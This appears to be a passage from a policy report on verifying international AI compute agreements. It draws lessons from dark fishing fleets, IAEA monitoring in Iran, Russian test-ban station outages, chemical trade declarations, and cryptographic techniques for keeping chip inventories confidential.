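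The three quarters of the fishing fleet missing from AIS were not necessarily hiding. Many of the vessels had no duty to carry AIS, some may have reported to their governments through VMS, and others were probably broadcasting where satellites receive the signal poorly. The missing vessels were also spread unevenly, which matters more for an inventory. AIS data alone made fishing activity in Europe and Asia look about equal, but radar showed that Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels. If only some states or companies connected their data centers to a compute verifier, the verifier's map would be distorted in the same way.

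Radar also misses some vessels. Kroodsma and colleagues examined 24 radar images of tuna fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific Oceans and found that radar had missed about a quarter of the broadcasting vessels. Nearly all the missed vessels were small. They used these known misses to estimate how many silent vessels the radar had missed. In the Indian Ocean area, north of Madagascar, they estimated 172 silent vessels, give or take 30, from 88 unexplained radar detections. Silent vessels accounted for about 35% of the longline fishing there and 10% in the Pacific area.

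A compute verifier could use this method by asking its satellite analysts to search for data centers without seeing the declared list. If they found 80% of the declared sites, they would probably have missed at least 20% of the undeclared ones, and more if states disguised the sites they didn't declare.

The most detailed study of a silent fleet is Park, Lee and colleagues' *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (2020), which combined AIS with three kinds of satellite image. The researchers used daytime photographs to find trawlers that work in pairs, radar to confirm their size and number, and night images to find vessels that attract squid with bright lights. Only a fraction of the vessels used AIS, but the AIS tracks led back to Chinese ports.

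Park and colleagues counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018. They estimate that the fleet caught more than $440 million worth of squid over the two years. The vessels fished illegally, either without permission from the Chinese and North Korean governments or with permission that breached UN sanctions. To check their satellite estimate of fishing days, the researchers compared it with an estimate based on the South Korean Coast Guard's counts of vessels crossing the boundary. The satellite estimate was 70% of the coast guard-based one in 2017 and 91% in 2018. Illegal fishing in the area later declined, according to Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*.

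The result is convincing because two independent methods agree, but the work required several satellite systems and local expertise. A verifier could do this for a few suspicious regions, but not for every gap in every feed.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The conflict between the United States and Iran has made it dangerous for ships to transmit on AIS. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, reports 39 AIS-tracked transits of the Strait of Hormuz in the week to August 7, about 4% of the level before the conflict.

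Many more ships were getting through the Strait of Hormuz than AIS showed. *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that UKMTO recorded 254 transits in the week to October 14, but only 42 of them came from AIS. The other 212 came from US figures on ships that American forces had helped, which UKMTO could not verify. A US admiral put the week's total at about 400. Official advice at the time warned that ships with AIS on faced a higher risk of attack.

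When most ships go silent for safety, analysts can infer almost nothing from any one ship's silence and have to use other evidence. For example, Hilotin (2026), in *Hormuz shipping mystery*, reports that Saudi oil loadings rose sevenfold while tankers were switching off AIS, so the fall in visible traffic did not reliably indicate how much oil was moving. Similarly, a data center whose feed had stopped could still appear in its electricity supplier's records.

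A ship that goes dark for safety can also look suspicious afterwards. Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, argues that what matters is whether the ship can later prove that it went dark for security and not concealment. The EU's rule for fishing vessels helps with this proof by requiring a captain who switches off AIS for safety to report it to the flag state. A data center operator could similarly file a short notice before planned maintenance, or as soon as possible after an emergency.

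Some ships transmit false signals, which is worse than silence. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes an Iranian tanker with no track record whose signal on November 23 showed it sailing past a US blockade, which was very unlikely. UKMTO's August overview also listed five ships under false flags.

A ship can broadcast the wrong position without meaning to, because AIS relies on satellite navigation, which others can disrupt. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near Hormuz was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional methods. The problem also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January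 29 incident involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach. A compute agreement that used GPS to locate chips would have the same weakness, which is another reason to prefer timed pings.

### Which silences deserve an inspection

Suppose that in any month 2% of data centers fall silent because of faults and 0.1% because the operator is concealing something. Concealment would then explain 1 in 21 silences, so inspectors who treated every silence as a violation would be wrong 20 times out of 21.

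A good test's alarms are also less reliable in settings where the base rate of deliberate gaps is lower. The error rates that Welch and colleagues report imply that about a third of the gaps in their test set were deliberate. Among 1,000 data centers over ten months, faults would cause 200 silences and concealment would cause 10. A rule with the same error rates would flag about 12 of these silences, of which only about 5 would be concealments. The share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 86% to 39%.

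A verifier can do better by giving honest operators several chances to clear themselves. Each check multiplies the odds of concealment by

(share of concealments still unresolved) / (share of faults still unresolved).

The table follows the same 210 silences through three checks. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Faults left | Concealments left | Share that are concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
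| All silences | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Still silent after a three-day repair deadline | 20 | 8 | 29% |
| No convincing backup report | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| Independent sensor contradicts the operator | 1 | 5 | 83% |

The repair deadline raises the odds that a silent site is concealing something more than any other step. Operators fix 90% of the faults in time, while only two of the ten concealers finish early and reconnect, so the odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8, from 1:20 to 8:20. Next, three quarters of the remaining honest operators send backup meter readings or an inspector's count, but two concealers send convincing false ones. Finally, the verifier compares the operator's account with a sensor that the operator doesn't control, such as the electricity company's meter. This check clears four of the five remaining honest sites and one of the six remaining concealers.

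Inspectors would then have six sites to visit instead of 210, and five of the visits would be justified. But half of the concealers would have escaped detection, so the verifier should also inspect a random sample of the sites it had cleared. It could also shorten the three-day deadline, which is long enough to load a few thousand chips onto trucks. EU fisheries authorities act after 12 hours. A shorter deadline would leave more genuine faults to investigate, so it would suit the largest sites best. While a site is silent, the verifier could count it at full capacity, an approach modeled on the emissions rules.

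The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that faults occur at a steady rate. The dispute over English fishing boats suggests that a supplier's failure could silence many sites at once. If 300 sites went silent this way, an operator with something to hide might cut its own feed the same day and blame the supplier. The verifier would need to confirm that each silent site used the failed service, and to read the stored data from every meter once the connection returned. If a government had ordered its sites to disconnect, the cause would be known and the calculated odds would no longer apply.

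## Remote monitoring of nuclear sites and test-ban stations, and what follows when a state cuts it

Iran has repeatedly restricted international monitoring of its nuclear program since 2021, and Russia may have ordered some of its test-ban stations to stop reporting in 2019. Both cases show how much other governments can learn when a state deliberately cuts off a monitoring feed.

### From a sealed camera to Vienna

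Between inspections, the IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras, electronic seals and radiation sensors. A surveillance camera's electronics sit in a sealed housing that records attempts to open it. Inside the housing, the camera signs and encrypts each image. It signs with a secret key, much as states sign the files they upload to the agency's portal. An electronic seal sends light around a fiber-optic loop threaded through a door or lid, and records the time if the loop opens.

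The camera has to sign its images inside the housing. If it sent unsigned images to a computer in the next room, the operator could feed old footage into the cable between them. Even a valid signature can't prove that the scene is genuine, because someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens. Inspectors therefore still visit to check the housing and the view. A data center's power meter would need similar visits, since it could sign accurate readings while some racks drew power from another cable.

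Many monitoring instruments at nuclear sites send their data over a network to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. The IAEA reports that this saves inspectors from traveling to collect the data and gives early warning of failing equipment. In Ukraine, unattended instruments have helped the agency keep track of material at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching. In the year to June 2025, the agency authorized image-recognition software to help review surveillance footage at seven facilities in Canada.

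The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, seals and other unattended systems that year above 99.9%, and credits duplicate equipment and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as

1 − (system failures / total system uses),

so there was less than one failure per thousand uses. This is not the share of hours for which the agency had data. On this definition, a camera could count as available while a government withheld its footage. A compute verifier could hope for equally reliable meters, but the figure says nothing about whether states would leave them connected.

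### Checking a step before it becomes irreversible

Finland plans to seal its spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters and bury them about 450 meters underground. Inspectors can't easily reopen a canister, so they need to confirm its contents before the operator welds it shut. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari et al., 2024) describes software that the IAEA and the European Commission are developing for this.

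The operator declares what it is going to do, and unattended instruments record what happens. The software combines the instruments' data and compares the result with the declaration. Shortly afterwards, it notifies both inspectorates, the Finnish authority and the operator that the data match, and inspectors act only at key decision points. The IAEA had a first prototype by mid-2025 and was developing another version for two facilities in Japan. No results from routine operation appear to have been published yet.

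A compute agreement could use this approach when an owner scraps chips. If an operator declared 500 chips for destruction, a camera and a scanner could confirm their serial numbers before the shredder started.

### How two sides can trust one sensor

A joint-use instrument serves both the IAEA and a national or regional authority. Authorities supply some of the cameras, and whoever supplies an instrument could rig it. Experience at Rokkasho showed that building in protection against tampering from the start is cheaper than adding it later.

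Both sides can first examine the design and software. The state could then supply ten identical units, and the agency could choose some to install and others to take apart to check that the units match the design. Each side then puts its own seal on the housing and receives its own copy of the data.

The type of signature also matters, because either side could forge a reading if both checked the data with the secret key that the sensor used to sign it. With public-key cryptography, the signing key stays inside the sensor and both sides hold only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The IAEA's newest electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, uses this method and was in place at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

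The host state also worries that the sensor might collect more than the state agreed to. A readable copy of everything the sensor sends lets the state check. Rivals in a compute agreement might accept one jointly tested power meter more easily than a sealed device supplied by the other side.

### The test-ban network and the explosion at Nyonoksa

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. Plans call for 321 stations, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Host countries run the stations. Each station digitally signs its data and sends them to a center in Vienna. Every state that has signed the treaty can obtain both the raw data and the center's analysis. Under IAEA safeguards, by contrast, a state's data go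 to the agency, and other governments learn mainly what the agency reports.

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a navy test range near the Russian village of Nyonoksa killed at least five nuclear specialists. American officials later blamed a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile. Two Russian air-sampling stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on August 10, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13.

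Governments with access to the data could see the gaps almost immediately, but the public learned of them about nine days after the first. The test-ban organization said the operators had reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not the organization's business. By August 20, Bilibino and Zalesovo were transmitting again and sending their backlog of data.

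If each station had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of four particular stations all failing that week would be one in 100 million, so the four outages very probably had a common cause. The cause could have been an order from Moscow or a fault in a shared network, and the outages alone don't show which. The timing makes an order more likely, though Russia never admitted to one.

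Cutting the four feeds could not hide the explosion. Three seismic stations and one that detects low-frequency sound had already detected it, and Russia's weather service later reported short-lived radioactive isotopes in samples from the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russia faced no formal penalty because the treaty was not in force.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the removal of the cameras

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal added monitoring beyond Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. Cameras recorded activity in the workshops that made centrifuges for enriching uranium, and an online monitor measured enrichment as it happened. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of verifying the deal, together with Iran's Additional Protocol,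 at €10.4 million a year.

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its own commitments a year later and stopped implementing them altogether on February 23, 2021. The cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the footage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021), Iran agreed to hand over the data at an unspecified later date, which was meant to preserve the IAEA's knowledge. The last extension of this arrangement ended that June.

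On June 8, 2022, the IAEA's Board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. Iran told the agency that night that it would remove monitoring equipment, and Director General Rafael Grossi informed the Board the next day. *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, from the United States Institute of Peace, includes a press conference transcript in which he lists the equipment as 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and a flow meter. He could not say what would happen to the 16 months of footage that Iran still held.

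World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* notes that about 40 other cameras stayed because Iran's binding safeguards agreement covered them. The equipment Iran removed had depended on a political deal. This is a reason to require data feeds in a compute treaty itself rather than in a side arrangement.

### Why a gap can't be repaired by switching the feed back on

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when an unbroken record connects what they once verified with what exists now. If they count 100 containers and seal the room, they can rely on that count as long as the seal is intact. If the seal breaks, they have to count again, and for some things a recount is not enough.

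Grossi said the agency could bridge a gap of three or four weeks because it knew Iran's facilities and their capacity well enough to project their output. After that, the projections would be too uncertain to serve as the baseline inventory for any renewed deal.

If a factory can make up to 20,000 AI chips a month, a one-month monitoring outage leaves at most 20,000 chips uncounted, and a six-month outage leaves at most 120,000. If inspectors find 70,000 new chips at declared sites after the six-month outage, the factory may have made only those, or up to 50,000 more may be somewhere else. The restored feed will count every chip made from then on, but it can't show how many were made during the outage. Factory records might help, if the verifier could trust them.

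Iran's centrifuges present the same problem. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that Iran let the IAEA put some cameras back under a later deal, but the agency concluded in its 2025 report that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and inventory. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* describes inspectors watching trucks deliver advanced centrifuges to the underground plant at Fordow. Iran had properly declared that it would install the machines, but the inspectors did not know where they had come from. A compute verifier could likewise receive an accurate declaration of 10,000 new chips and be unable to tell how many others the same factory had made.

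Items that inspectors registered before a gap in monitoring are easier to account for afterward. If the verifier has the serial numbers of 40,000 chips and later finds all 40,000, it has re-established its baseline, but it still doesn't know what the chips computed during the gap.

### The attacks of June 2025 and afterwards

IAEA inspectors visited Fordow on June 10, 2025. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The strikes therefore interrupted the monitoring before Iran decided not to resume it fully.

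The IAEA estimated that on June 13 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its goal of detecting a loss within one month also applies to highly enriched uranium, so by the end of July it was telling Iran that verification was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

On September 9, 88 days after the attacks began, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on inspection procedures. Iran declared it void on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed sites in the 72 days the agreement lasted.

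Satellites were a poor substitute. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. New American and Israeli attacks on February 28 then stopped all inspections in the country until early June, when inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026).

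Little had changed by November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on time, on June 12, 2025, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due there, and without their visit the declaration was of little use.

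### What a cut-off tells others, and what it can't do

These cut-offs were noticed quickly. The Board knew of Iran's 2022 decision within a day, and signatories could see the gaps in the Russian data as they happened. A missing annual declaration, by contrast, could have gone unnoticed for months.

The motive is much harder to establish. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency talks on monitoring could not resume under threat of American attack. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, and Grossi has told Iran that its legal duties do not depend on the removal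 of perceived threats. A government might refuse access because it fears attack or because it is cheating, and a verifier can't tell which from the refusal alone.

Formal consequences came slowly and have not restored access. UN sanctions resolutions on Iran applied again from September 28, 2025, though Iran considers them invalid. On June 10, 2026, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to condemn Iran's year-long failure to provide information and access. That resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), still left open when the Board would send its report on Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

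A feed can show promptly that access has ended, but it can't compel a state to restore access. A compute agreement should therefore specify the response in advance. For example, it could require consultations within two days and an inspection within a week. If the gap lasted too long for the verifier to project the state's inventory from earlier data, the other parties could suspend their own limits on chips. That threat would deter a state that valued its rivals' restraint, but a state that wanted the agreement to collapse could trigger the suspension by disconnecting its meters.

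## Reporting less through totals, threshold flags and sealed records

A government has less reason to disconnect a feed that reveals little. A full chip inventory would show where a state's computing power is, which would help competitors and anyone planning an attack. To enforce a limit, a verifier only needs to know whether the state is under it, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* prefers declarations that preserve confidentiality. But reporting less also leaves the verifier with less information to check.

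### Five ways to report one inventory

Suppose an agreement limits a state to 500,000 chips, and the state has 450,000 across four sites. The table lists the forms its report could take, from most to least revealing. A threshold flag shows only whether a quantity is above or below an agreed level.

| Report | What the verifier receives | How an inspector could expose an undercount |
|---|---|---|
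| Full records | Serial number, type, site, owner and status of every chip | Find one chip that is not on the list |
| Site totals | 200,000, 130,000, 80,000 and 40,000 | Count the chips at one site |
| National total | 450,000 | Count site after site until the sum passes 450,000 |
| Band | 400,001 to 500,000 | Count site after site until the sum passes 500,000 |
| Threshold flag | "Not above 500,000" | The same |

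The last column changes most between site totals and the national total. An inspector can disprove a site total by visiting one building, but can disprove a national total that way only if the building holds more chips than the whole country declared.

### What changes in a total give away

Suppose the state reported 410,000 chips last month and 450,000 this month, and satellite images show that one new site opened in between. The site probably holds about 40,000 chips. The estimate would be slightly off if other sites changed too. If the state also retired 3,000 old chips elsewhere, the new site would hold 43,000.

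If a rival then estimates that the new site's computing equipment draws 70 MW, it can work out that each chip accounts for 1.75 kW, which suggests a newer 1,000-watt model rather than an H100.

Bands of 100,000 would hide the opening, because 410,000 and 450,000 fall in the same band. But even a flag can leak a total when it changes. Suppose the state also had to report each month whether it had passed an early-warning level of 400,000, and a rival knew the state's stock was growing by 3% a month. In the first month the flag read "above", the rival would know the total was between 400,000 and 412,000. A flag set at the legal limit leaks least, since it never changes while the state complies.

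The agreement should also fix the thresholds in advance. If the verifier could choose a new threshold for each question, it could halve the range each time, and seven answers would narrow a range of 100,000 chips to fewer than 800.

### Delay, rounding and noise

Delaying a report by three months would keep the new site's size secret only for that long. It would also give a violator three more months before anyone noticed. The verifier could instead receive the figures at once and pass them to other governments later, if the state trusted the verifier's staff.

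Rounding to the nearest 50,000 would turn the two totals into 400,000 and 450,000, so a rival could tell only that the true increase was between zero and 100,000. However, a state with 520,000 chips would report 500,000 and appear to comply. Rounding up avoids this problem, because a state with 500,001 chips has to report 550,000. It also hides the new site, since both totals become 450,000. But the verifier can no longer notice an unexplained rise of 40,000 or compare the total closely with trade records.

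Adding random noise works worse for a fixed limit. Suppose the state adds a random number with a standard deviation of 20,000 to each month's total. If the stock stayed the same for a year, a rival could average the twelve reports and reduce the uncertainty to about 5,800. The verifier would have to set the alarm at about 533,000 chips to keep false alarms at 5% for a state exactly at its limit. A state with 520,000 chips would then set it off only about one month in four. The state might also pick a number that suits it instead of a random one, so both sides would need to generate the number together.

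### Totals and flags in chemical declarations

The OPCW has long experience with national totals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare yearly national totals for each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) require every company that trades in these chemicals to report, whatever the quantity. If three areas of a site produce 50, 30 and 45 units, the company reports 125, and the national authority adds this to other companies' figures. Reporting doesn't automatically make the company subject to OPCW inspection. Under 2003 U.S. regulations, the government adds up companies' trade reports on Schedule 3 chemicals and does not send the OPCW the company-specific information in them.

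States can also use a threshold flag. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives the example of a country that exported 11 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and declared it as "<30 tonnes", because the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes.

The exporter's and importer's totals usually disagree. The OPCW (2025) reports discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers above the thresholds that states declared for 2023. *MATCH 2.0*, a study of chemical trade records by the Stimson Center think tank, reports a rate between 66% and 74% for each of the previous six years (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025).

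Many of the known causes of discrepancies are mundane. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes, and others read it as fifteen hundred. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two states may declare it in different years, which creates a discrepancy in both years. Some states apply the reporting threshold to each company when they should apply it to the national total. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporting state leaves out its smaller traders and declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical, while the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes.

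Threshold flags can hide errors as well as confidential information. In another OPCW example, the exporting state mistakenly records 20 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical as another. It declares "<30 tonnes" of the first chemical, and the importing state declares 32. The OPCW can't subtract a flag from a number, so it reports no discrepancy for that chemical, although the exporter's records are 20 tonnes too low. The error is noticeable only because the second chemical's totals differ by 35 tonnes.

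Chips would avoid some of these problems, since nobody measures them by volume or concentration. But a compute agreement would still need one rule for chips in transit and one threshold that every state applied the same way.

It would also need a faster way to resolve discrepancies. The OPCW notifies states of discrepancies in the summer, and resolving them can take several months to more than a year. A total contains no invoice numbers, so each authority has to go back to its companies to find the shipment responsible. Vestergaard and colleagues tested a shared ledger in which the exporting and importing companies both record each shipment. The software flags any mismatch for the companies to correct, then generates the national totals. The test covered 49 chemicals but used fictional states and companies, so it doesn't show whether real ones would share their data. A chip ledger could similarly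 match individual transfers by serial number and send the verifier only the total.

### Sealing an inventory with one code

A cryptographic commitment would let a state lock in its full records now and reveal parts of them later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a system for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks, but North Korea could expect it to become a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would first commit to the list, then reveal it site by site as the talks progressed. The proposal develops an idea from *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017).

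The system depends on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. Anyone with the record can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly find another record that produces the same code. Changing 40,000 to 40,001 in the record gives a completely different code.

If a record contained only a chip count, a rival could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched. The state therefore adds a long random number to each record. It then builds a hash tree, shown here for the four-site inventory:

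1. The state hashes each site's record to get four codes, H1 to H4.
2. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 and H34 together to get the top code, which it signs and publishes.
4. Later, an inspector picks site 3. The state hands over that site's record, which lists 80,000 chips, with its random number and the codes H4 and H12.
5. The inspector hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. If the result matches the published top code, this is the record that the state originally sealed.

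The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other three records. The method also scales well, since opening one record in a tree of about 1,000 sites takes only ten codes from the rest of the tree.

A match proves that nobody has changed the record, but not that it was true. If site 3 held 95,000 chips when the state sealed a record of 80,000, the codes would still match, so someone has to count the chips. The commitment prevents the state from correcting the record after learning where the inspector is going. With a proof of the sum, it would also let an inspector test a national total one site at a time.

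### Choosing which records to open

Suppose a state has 40 sites and has falsified the records of two. If inspectors open five records at random and count the chips at those sites, they have a 24% chance of finding at least one false record. Opening 20 raises the chance to 76% but reveals half the inventory.

The odds are worse if the state chooses the order of inspections. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive, and inspecting those would reveal little about the rest. Choosing sites with a public source of random numbers would be fairer. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests this for a state that wants to show, without a treaty, that it is keeping to a limit on missiles. Random numbers would select silos from a sealed declaration, and satellites would check that they were empty.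 Satellites can't count chips inside a building, so inspectors would still have to visit sites under a compute agreement.

Sealing the inventory also lets a state caught with a secret data center claim that the site was in one of the unopened records. Philippe and colleagues prevent this by giving every point on a map grid its own place in the tree. A grid with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart puts 151,200 points over North Korea, of which perhaps 100 to 200 would contain a declared site. For every other point, the state in effect seals the word "nothing". A rival that suspects a location names its coordinates, and the state must open enough of that record to show whether it declared a site there. If it did, inspectors can check the details on a later visit, and if not, a special inspection follows. Naming the coordinates may, however, expose one of the rival's intelligence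 sources.

Each record can have layers, so the state could confirm a site's location without revealing how many chips it holds.

The North Korean plan assumes that the state freezes production and doesn't move items between sites. Chip inventories change constantly, so a state would have to seal a new tree often, perhaps daily. Each new commitment would include a hash of the previous one, which binds the state to its whole history. The verifier would receive only a short code each day, but if it later doubted the July 3 declaration, it could ask to see a site's record for that date. A state could therefore report daily without disclosing its full inventory, at least for as long as the cryptography remains secure.

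### Proving that the total is below the limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement about sealed data is true without revealing the data. Here it would show that the sealed site counts add up to no more than 500,000.

One method uses commitments that a verifier can add without opening. In a Pedersen commitment, the state seals a count v with a random number r as

C = g^v × h^r,

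where g and h are public values and the arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can feasibly work backward to v. Multiplying the four sites' commitments adds the exponents, which gives

g^450,000 × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄).

The state can prove that the sealed national total is at most 500,000 chips. It must also prove that no site's count is negative. Otherwise, it could invent a site with −100,000 chips to cancel out real ones.

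Cryptocurrency exchanges already use proofs of this kind, as Mohamed and Karame (2026) explain in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*. An exchange seals its customers' balances, proves that they add up to no more than some amount, and shows that it owns at least that much. In an early design, each branch of the hash tree carried an unsealed subtotal. If the four-site inventory used that design, opening site 3 would reveal that site 4 held 40,000 chips and that sites 1 and 2 together held 330,000. Newer designs seal the subtotals or leave them out.

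The computing time is manageable. Binance, a large exchange, reportedly needs about one minute on a 32-core machine for every 700 customers. If a chip's record took as long to process as a customer's balance, a proof covering 450,000 chips would take about 11 hours on one such machine. A proof covering only a few dozen site totals should take much less time.

Cheating by omission is a bigger problem. Customers are supposed to check that the exchange has included their balances, but Mohamed and Karame point out that a customer can secretly agree to stay silent while the exchange records a balance of zero. Data center operators would be even less reliable, because many would side with their own government. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring a customer's signature for every change, so that a customer who signs for a zero balance can't claim the money later. This deters customers, who could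 lose their savings, but an operator that signed for zero chips would still have the chips. A compute verifier would need evidence from outsiders, such as the seller's record of where the chips went.

Exchanges can also borrow assets just before an audit. Similarly, a state could ship 50,000 chips to a friendly country before the monthly counting date and bring them back afterwards. More frequent proofs, or counting dates that the verifier picks at short notice, would make this much harder.

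### A prototype for tracking warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies the same tools to individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner seals a record of the event and proves that the change follows the treaty's rules, such as a limit on journey time. If a blizzard delays a train past the limit, the owner can't produce the normal proof, so it flags an exception and explains it to the other side.

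Generating a proof took about 33 minutes on a rented cloud computer, after more than four minutes of preparation. Checking it took less than 25 milliseconds, and the proof was 384 bytes long. If each change to a chip's record needed its own proof, 1,000 changes a day would require about 26 such machines running around the clock. Part of the computation is there for political reasons, because the prototype runs both an American and a Russian hash function so that neither country has to trust the other's. Perry and Zhukov note that a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs could cut the work of hashing more than a hundredfold.

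The prototype's main rules apply to single updates rather than a national total, so a chip agreement would have to add a proof of the total. The records themselves also have to be true. Perry and Zhukov argue that the American and Russian warhead databases are trustworthy because errors in them would be dangerous for their owners. This argument is weaker for a cloud company's asset register, because a missing chip is far less dangerous than a missing warhead.

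Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping records private by having an AI system read the sensitive data and output only a harmless result, such as whether a limit has been exceeded. They think this could take one to four years to develop. Both sides would have to trust the model, and it would have to resist attempts to trick it into revealing more.

### Adding numbers that nobody will share

A zero-knowledge proof works when one party knows all the figures. Secure multiparty computation is for cases where nobody does, for example because cloud companies refuse to show their chip counts to each other or to their government. Each company splits its count into random pieces that add up to the true number, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. In thousands of chips:

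| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 310 | −200 | 200 |
| Company B | −40 | 20 | 150 | 130 |
| Company C | 250 | −200 | 70 | 120 |
| Sum of pieces | 300 | 130 | 20 | 450 |

Each company publishes only the sum of the pieces in its column. The three sums add up to 450,000 chips, and no company has seen another's count.

The total can still reveal an individual count, because A and B could pool their figures and subtract them from 450,000 to get C's. With only two parties, each could work out the other's count alone. Two rival states with a combined cap would therefore need a longer calculation that revealed only whether they were under it. Multiparty computation also can't stop a company from entering a false number, so each count should match a commitment that inspectors can later open.

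### Sealing a data center's traffic

A state could also seal records of what its chips do. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries data into or out of an AI data center, to hash everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator would send it to a facility that checked it without exposing its contents. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undisclosed work, such as a secretly trained model. The design needs no processor that both sides have to trust, and building a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The taps would not count chips, so a verifier would also need a sealed inventory.

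## Protecting the data feed when the parties are rivals

Even a sealed or summarized report needs equipment to produce it, a channel to carry it and a place to store it, and rival states would worry about all three. The reporting state, or host, fears that others will use the data to spy on it, attack its data centers or copy its companies' methods. It also fears that the reporting channel will give outsiders a way into its networks. The receiving state fears false figures, altered sensors and a feed that stops when the data is most needed.

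Some of these risks come with any declaration, while others are new.

| Risk | Annual paper return | Live feed |
|---|---|---|
| Spies learn what a state has | One snapshot a year | Every change, within hours or days |
| An enemy uses the list to plan an attack | Yes | Yes, and it can see which sites are busy |
| Competitors learn trade secrets | Chip types, counts and customers | Patterns of use as well |
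| Attackers enter a data center through the reporting equipment | No | New |
| An outsider uses the equipment to shut down chips | No | New |
| An official files false figures | Yes | Yes, though meters make some lies harder |
| Someone alters a sensor or steals its signing key | No | New |
| Reports stop | Others notice at the next deadline | Others notice in hours, but outsiders can also cause it |
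| A thief copies the verifier's archive | Slow and bulky | Quick, with far more to copy |
| A spy records encrypted reports and decrypts them years later | No, if a courier carries the paper | New |

### Confidentiality

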